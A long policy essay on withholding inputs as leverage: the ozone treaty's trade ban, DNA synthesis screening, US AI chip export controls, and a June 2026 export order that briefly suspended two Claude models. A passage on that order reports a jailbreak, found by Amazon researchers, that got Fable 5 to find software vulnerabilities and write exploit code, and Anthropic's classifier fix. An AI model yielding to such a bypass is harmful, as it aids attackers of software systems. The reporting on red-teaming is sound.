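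The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their use of CFCs and restricted their trade with countries that stayed out. The original text in UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members. Amendments have since extended the import ban to other groups of chemicals. A country outside the treaty could keep or regain access to trade if the members agreed that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

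The input in this case was access to other countries' chemicals and customers, and the members held it jointly. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has long argued that the ban changed what a country gained by joining. Suppose a country has 100 trading partners. Giving up CFCs costs it 10 and brings it 4 in protection from radiation, so without a trade ban it would stay out. Under the ban, it loses trade worth 0.1 with every partner that makes the opposite choice. If n partners have joined, the country's net gain from joining is

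4 − 10 + 0.1n − 0.1(100 − n) = 0.2n − 16.

| Partners already in the treaty | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|
| 0 | −16 |
| 50 | −6 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 100 | +4 |

The country stays out of the treaty if it would have fewer than 80 partners and joins if it would have more. Each new member gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to join. This turns the free-riding problem into an assurance game, like the one between developers who would hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same.

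Linking trade to a shared benefit can make it stable for every country to join a treaty, but it is also stable for every country to stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude from a simple model that, "at best", the link creates a game with these two stable outcomes. The Montreal Protocol's drafters delayed its effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. This reduced the risk of a failed start, because no country had to give up trade with most of the market in the hope that others would join later.

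The members also had a reason to carry out the threat. Without a ban, their own producers would have lost business to factories in countries that hadn't joined. Barrett doubts that the same approach would work as well for climate change. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer. It finds that an embargo can stabilise a global agreement, make no difference or backfire, depending on how large those differences are.

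### Did the trade ban make the ozone treaty work?

Almost every country joined, and members hardly had to use the ban. This may be because the threat of a ban was very effective, or because countries would have joined without it.

The strongest reason to doubt that the ban mattered much is that giving up CFCs was cheap for rich countries. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. DuPont, the world's largest producer, announced that year that it would stop making CFCs and was developing substitutes. The United States would probably have acted without any threat, because its benefit (b) far exceeded its cost (c).

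Poorer countries had less to spend and more urgent problems. China and India stayed out at first, even though the treaty included the trade ban from the start. They could make CFCs for their own large home markets, so losing foreign trade hurt them less than it would have hurt a small exporter. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that they joined because of the fund.

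The ban probably mattered most for countries in between, which exported refrigerators or cars with air conditioning and could not count on a large home market. It also discouraged countries from taking in CFC factories that moved from elsewhere. The substitutes and the fund would not have prevented such moves as directly, at least while CFCs were still cheaper.

Smugglers still brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s, and members responded by requiring import and export licences, which the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes as mandatory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Members could detect this breach without relying on government reports because the chemical shows up in air samples.

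### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's specification. Almost all of these orders are harmless, but a buyer could try to obtain genetic material from a dangerous virus or bacterium. The supplier is an input holder because it can refuse to ship. Screening means checking whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for placing it.

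The suppliers began screening voluntarily. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a common screening protocol. The US government issued voluntary guidance for all suppliers in 2010 and updated it in 2023. Screening protects a company from supplying an attacker, but it costs money and slows down some orders, so a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster. Unlike the biologists who paused their recombinant DNA work in 1974, suppliers have to accept these disadvantages indefinitely.

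The consortium estimates that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's capacity. If a similar share of countries had given up CFCs, the world would have gained most of the benefit, because every tonne kept out of the air helps. Screening by 80 percent of the market may provide far less than 80 percent of the protection, because a buyer who means harm needs only one supplier and can take a refused order to a non-member. Non-members also weaken the scheme by making it more expensive for members to remain careful.

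Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public in 2024, most of the suppliers tested, including some consortium members, filled orders that screening should have stopped. Suppliers may have improved since then, but under a voluntary scheme no regulator has the power to check.

### From voluntary screening to proposals for law

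In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they were screening. The condition was meant to give suppliers a commercial reason to screen every customer. It would rarely stop an attacker directly, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant.

A supplier that would spend $1 million a year on screening and makes $3 million a year in profit from federally funded laboratories will screen if it would otherwise lose those customers. A supplier that makes only $500,000 from them will give up their business instead. The condition therefore has the least effect on suppliers with few federally funded customers, including many abroad, and an attacker could still buy from those suppliers. The condition also relied on suppliers' own declarations.

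The requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 still proposed to keep the link to federal funding, and to enforce it instead of relying on suppliers' declarations. The United States entered 2026 without a working version of the requirement. Early that year Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders from all customers.

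Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, and it was still voluntary at the start of 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. It would also cover sellers of machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, since these are another substitute for a screened supplier. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

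A law would remove the advantage that careless suppliers have over careful ones in the same market, and a regulator could check their screening. The law would have less effect when the supplier and customer are both in a country without one. The ozone treaty's members dealt with a similar problem by refusing to trade with non-members. Governments could likewise bar their laboratories from buying from suppliers that don't screen, but that would pressure only suppliers that want those laboratories as customers.

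### How well the comparison with AI holds

In these cases, refusal worked best when the suppliers withholding an input had first got the other suppliers to join them. South Korea couldn't turn to Canada or France, but Pakistan could buy centrifuge parts from European firms, and a refused DNA customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The same condition applies to AI chips, which have few suppliers but rich buyers with strong reasons to find substitutes.

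It also helped that those refused an input could keep most of what they wanted. South Korea gave up a reprocessing plant but kept its reactors, and countries that gave up CFCs kept their refrigerators. There are fewer such bargains in frontier AI. For example, the ability to find software flaws is valuable both to a company defending its systems and to a criminal attacking them. A developer that gives up a dangerous capability may also give up much of its product, which raises c.

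The conditions on nuclear supply and ozone-depleting chemicals were also easier to check. Inspectors can measure plutonium and scientists can measure CFCs in the air, but nobody has an equally good measure of a model's safety. DNA screening is a closer parallel to AI, because suppliers have to judge the customer's intent as well as the contents of the order. The holder of an input can impose a clear condition on AI developers, such as giving evaluators access, but a developer could meet it and still release a dangerous model.

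Nuclear fuel also runs out, so a supplier that becomes worried can stop the next delivery. But a chip keeps working for years after the sale. Cloud computing is more like fuel, because the provider can cut off a customer at any time. A government that wants continuing influence over a developer would therefore do better to attach its conditions to rented computing than to chips the developer already owns.

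## Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a government licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. This is the largest attempt by any government to withhold an input from AI developers. The United States can attempt it because the chips depend on a handful of firms, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, whose work nobody else can yet match.

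### Why so few firms can make an AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers train AI models on, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced processors. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project a pattern using light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. TSMC and Samsung both depend on its equipment for their most advanced chips, according to OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023). Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. A factory can still draw very fine lines with them by exposing the same layer several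 times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An exporter first checks whether its chip is on the US Commerce Department's control list. The main test is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The exporter then checks the destination and the buyer. If it needs a licence, it applies to the department, which can refuse. For AI chips going to China, officials have mostly applied a presumption of denial.

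Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia, even though it never enters the United States. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if the manufacturer made it directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology. TSMC uses American design software and American machines for etching and coating silicon, so the rule covers its advanced AI chips even when a Chinese company designed them.

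The United States used the foreign direct product rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and extended it to AI chips in 2022. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, added two more versions that cover chipmaking equipment. It also placed controls on high-bandwidth memory.

TSMC obeys US export controls because it can't run its factories without American tools and its largest customers are American. If a government without that leverage wrote the same rule, foreign companies could ignore it.

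### The Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines

The United States could not use its own export rules to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Those rules covered a foreign machine bound for China only if American components made up more than 25 percent of its value, and eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography* reports that ASML's machines fell short of that. Washington therefore had to ask the Dutch government to block the sales.

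ASML had a Chinese order for an EUV machine and a Dutch licence to export it. American officials, including Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, lobbied the Dutch from late 2018 to mid-2019 to cancel the sale. According to Alper, in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government didn't renew it within the usual eight-week review period. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House that summer, American officials gave him an intelligence report. In January 2020 the American ambassador confirmed the pressure, saying that such technology "does not belong in certain places" (DutchNews.nl, *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China*, 2020).

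The Dutch government could block the export of an EUV machine to China by leaving the export application unanswered, without proving that China would misuse the machine or announcing a refusal. According to Tech Monitor, none of ASML's EUV machines has ended up in China. ASML is the only company that makes them, and smuggling one would be close to impossible because it weighs about 180 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it.

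Withholding the EUV machines also cost ASML little. Other customers wanted them, and ASML still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 because it could keep shipping older equipment. But by 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was using older DUV machines in place of EUV machines to make a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei. The Dutch started requiring licences for the better DUV models only that year. In December 2025, more than six years after the Dutch began withholding EUV machines, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of one, though it had not yet produced a working chip.

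### From October 2022 to December 2026

American policy on the chips themselves has been much less steady.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the most powerful AI chips going to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to pass them |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
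| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Let Nvidia resume H20 sales |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

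The 2022 limits covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap, and Nvidia then designed the H20 for China to comply with the new limits. President Trump's administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

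Eight months after banning the H20, the administration agreed to sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the United States was to receive 25 percent of the proceeds. This arrangement replaced a prohibition with what Robert Cooter calls a price.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for licensing AI chip exports to China. The exporter must show that the exports won't delay American customers' chip orders, and its shipments to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and guard against unauthorised remote use.

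The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would have remained mostly barred from buying them. Data-centre operators could have earned standing permission to receive chips, and companies from the United States and the 18 allies would have received the broadest permission (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). The rule also put the weights of some advanced closed models under export control. Industry and several allies protested, and the next administration dropped the rule before most of it took effect.

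The current rules date from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H200 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

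Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control rented access to chips as it controls exports. The same month, a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales to China as it can arms sales. Neither bill appears to have become law.

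### What buyers learn from reversals

Suppose a Chinese company that uses Nvidia chips could move its software to Chinese chips for $30 million, and would lose $100 million if an export ban came before it had moved. It will move if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 30 percent.

If supply is reliable, a Chinese company might put the chance of being cut off at 10 percent and stay with Nvidia. Under a permanent ban, it has to switch to other chips. After the United States stopped and restarted H20 sales, the company might put the chance at 50 percent, so it buys all the Nvidia chips it can get and switches anyway. American officials defended the H20 sales partly as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but a few months of sales can't do that if buyers expect another ban. Beijing made dependence even less likely by discouraging companies from buying the H20.

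Reversals also affect the companies that are supposed to enforce the rules. After May 2025, a data-centre operator in Southeast Asia had reason to think that the US government wouldn't follow through. The November rule then gave operators already serving large Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal are also contestable. An operator that thought it had complied may conclude that complying offers little protection, which weakens the threat of refusal for the next operator.

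Morrison Foerster, however, sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls since 2022, despite uneven progress. A buyer planning five years ahead might therefore expect to be refused chips later, even if sales are allowed now.

The reversals partly reflect a split among US officials. The Commerce Department normally drafts chip rules, but its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". House Democrats are also seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted Nvidia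 chips, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

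Estimates of how many restricted AI chips have reached China vary widely. The think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis now counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling draw 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. SemiAnalysis's total is less than a third of the capacity in Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone.

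The controls applied to the hardware itself, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia processors could also legally rent them in another country. TechSpot describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. In June 2026, officials confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies already needed licences to buy chips anywhere outside the United States, but this requirement didn't stop them from renting chips owned by someone else (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

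The November rule seems to be having an effect. Within about two weeks, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled. It expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them on chips abroad. Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud providers to verify the identity and location of the people using its advanced chips (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Nvidia will therefore help police sales from which it profits. A similar arrangement, in which banks police card security, has worked poorly.

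### Do the controls slow China down or speed up substitution?

Supporters can point out that Chinese companies pay smugglers and rent capacity overseas to use American chips, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek, the leading Chinese developer, said that access to advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Chinese chip output has also been small. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, about as many as smugglers may have brought into China the year before. Huawei reportedly planned, however, to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026.

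Even some of that output depended on processor dies that TSMC had unknowingly made for Huawei, which ordered them in large numbers through another company. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check more carefully who they were making chips for.

Critics reply that a ban on American chips gives Chinese manufacturers the customers they most lacked. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may be giving Huawei and Cambricon customers that subsidies never could. Each customer who switches also improves the software for Chinese chips, which makes it easier for the next one to leave Nvidia. Castellano writes for investors, and a loss to Nvidia isn't necessarily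 a loss to American security, but the mechanism is plausible.

But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the ban. OSW estimated that China spent around $150 billion on its chip industry between 2014 and 2020, more than any other country. The controls may have increased demand for Chinese chips, but they did not start the effort to make them.

Controls on chipmaking equipment do more to limit substitution by Chinese chips than controls on chips do, and they have seen fewer reversals. The December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its own chip industry (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). A ban on chips alone works against the second aim because it leaves the market to Chinese factories. Withholding lithography machines and memory as well makes it harder for those factories to supply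 that market.

The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle whether export controls work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is a short lead after three years of controls, but Chinese developers might have caught up already without them. They can also learn from American models and published research whatever chips they use. A country with fewer chips may also build a good model but be unable to run as many copies of it, which the gap doesn't measure.

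### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Withholding chips has less effect if developers learn to do the same work with fewer of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how quickly this is happening. It places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then estimates how much capability rises with compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and attributes any further improvement over time to better algorithms.

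In their model, capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁴ in roughly two and a half years. The estimate is very uncertain, because the yearly factor could be anything from 1 (no progress) to 50, depending on which Llama family k is taken from.

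Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, although it thinks the change would affect it more than most of its rivals (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

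An H200 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months, so about 32,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time. If SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is right, China has enough smuggled chips for more than twenty such runs at once. The 760 H200s that a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese customers before reaching the new limit could do nearly 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than twice Scher and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek's R1 model.

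These sums make the controls look weaker than they are. No single developer in China owns all the smuggled chips, and developers use a great deal of compute on experiments before the final training run. Kaplan still considers compute one of the most important resources in AI research. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, and may help them more than others. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves a tenth of the compute on a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. If many techniques are like that, a developer short of chips gains less from each discovery. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this.

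Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for longer than they can keep a particular capability out of reach. Algorithmic progress has a limited effect on the United States' lead over China, because the United States benefits from it too. But it also reduces the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so the controls can only delay someone from building a model that can help make a biological weapon.

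### The other suppliers have to agree

The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, the main international arrangement for such controls, leaves export decisions to each member country. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee in which any member could veto another's exports to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's 42 members agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, but none can block another's export licences. Russia is a member and can therefore hold up additions to the lists, while Taiwan is not a member. As van Gerven points out in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, the United States could appeal to Wassenaar over the Chinese order for an EUV machine but had no formal means of making ASML halt the sale.

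The United States has relied on separate understandings with the Netherlands and with Japan, which makes much of the remaining chipmaking equipment. Shortly before January 2024, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence to export two models of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine (ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older models, so ASML applied to its own government instead of the American one (ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024). Washington got controls it wanted, but Dutch ministers now decide on the applications, and a later Dutch government could approve them.

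The foreign direct product rule lets the United States act without this consent, but using it has drawbacks. Each use gives foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American technology from their products. The five countries in the November rule include Singapore and Thailand, which have long worked closely with the American armed forces.

China can also restrict exports. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. After Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The H200 decision followed in December. The nuclear suppliers rarely faced a customer that could withhold something equally important from them.

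### Attaching safety conditions to compute

So far, export controls have mostly determined who gets chips and have done little to regulate how safely they are used. The January 2026 conditions for an H200 licence cover American supply, military use, performance and remote access, but don't require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to regulating safety because data-centre operators had to meet security standards to get standing permission, which would have helped protect model weights from theft.

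Officials don't consider how carefully a Chinese developer runs its laboratory when they decide whether to license chip exports to it. The threat of refusal therefore gives the developer no incentive to make its models safer, however much it needs the chips.

A government could change this by making access to large amounts of compute conditional on outside testing. Parts of such a system already exist. The November rule requires data centres to identify their big Chinese customers, and Nvidia's new tool is supposed to verify users. But export law covers only what crosses a border or goes to a foreign person. Most frontier developers are American and use chips at home, so imposing conditions on them would require a new law or their suppliers' agreement.

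Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. They would cap the share that goes to research on making models more capable, which is 64 percent for the company in their example, and have companies use the rest to serve customers or study safety. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, which they think is probably not enough.

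Such a cap depends on distinguishing capabilities research from other research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. They conclude that no definition can be exact, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research through. Companies would then have less compute for some of the safety work the cap is meant to encourage.

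Scher and colleagues go much further, proposing an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners used them. Because better algorithms would make a run of 10²⁴ operations steadily more dangerous, the agreement would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

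Kaplan's disclosure made compute-based plans look harder to enforce. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a hidden project could get by with a smaller cluster. Another user replied that Kaplan's claim covered most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the implications depend largely on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

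Safety conditions also conflict with the purpose the controls have served since 2022. To influence a Chinese developer, the United States would have to sell it chips once it met the conditions and keep selling them. American officials who want to keep China behind would object. After the H20, the developer would also have good reason to doubt that the sales would last.

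## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, three days after their release. The department relied on export law, which the government had never used to control access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary review of new models in an order that disclaimed any power to license them.

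### From a voluntary review to a compulsory order

Executive Order 14409 appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. The partners used it to fix their own systems first, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

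The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases.

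The order's disclaimer bars reading "this section" as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. The disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power over exports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
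| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg published the letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government |
| 26 June | The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 became available again worldwide |

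The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern.

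The concern turned out to come from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

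### What changed in 18 days

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a technical fix and a set of promises. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

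Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing work, but the promise of early access is close to what the executive order had asked developers to do voluntarily.

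The government has published much less. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. "Alignment" could refer to the classifier, the four commitments or something else, so another developer could not learn from the post what would have satisfied the department sooner.

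### Permission as a needed input

The Commerce Department withheld permission to serve customers rather than taking away chips, electricity or staff. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia chips may rent or smuggle them, but Anthropic couldn't get an export license from anyone else. The department could also act alone, whereas the United States needed another government's help to stop ASML's sales to China.

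Permission also differs from a physical input because a developer can proceed without it. Anthropic's computers could have kept running Fable 5 after the letter arrived, so the refusal worked only because the company feared the penalties for ignoring it, which under export law can include prison. An American company with billions of dollars in contracts will obey, but a developer outside American jurisdiction might not.

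The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use both models, but the Council on Foreign Relations observed that in practice it amounted to a blanket ban. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using its services. Even a check that wrongly let through only 1 percent of foreign users would have given a million people unlicensed access if Fable 5 had 100 million foreign users.

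Anthropic could still sell its older models, so it stood to lose only the extra value of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over those models, V − A in the earlier formula. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. If it can sort users by citizenship next time, it would lose only its foreign customers under a similar order, which would also make the order easier for the government to issue.

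### Is using a model an export?

When someone sends a question to Fable 5, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls and only the answer goes back to the user. To control that exchange under export law, the Commerce Department has to establish four things:

1. It may impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.
2. The model is technology that the export rules cover.
3. Letting a foreign national use the model exports or releases that technology.
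4. The provisions it relied on apply to foreign nationals of every country.

The department's power to act by letter is well established. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

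The model's weights also fit export law reasonably well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", although in 2025 the administration dropped the rule that would have put some weights on the control list. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a plausible defense for Anthropic. But the company would struggle to argue both that offering access to a model makes it widely available and that access doesn't release it.

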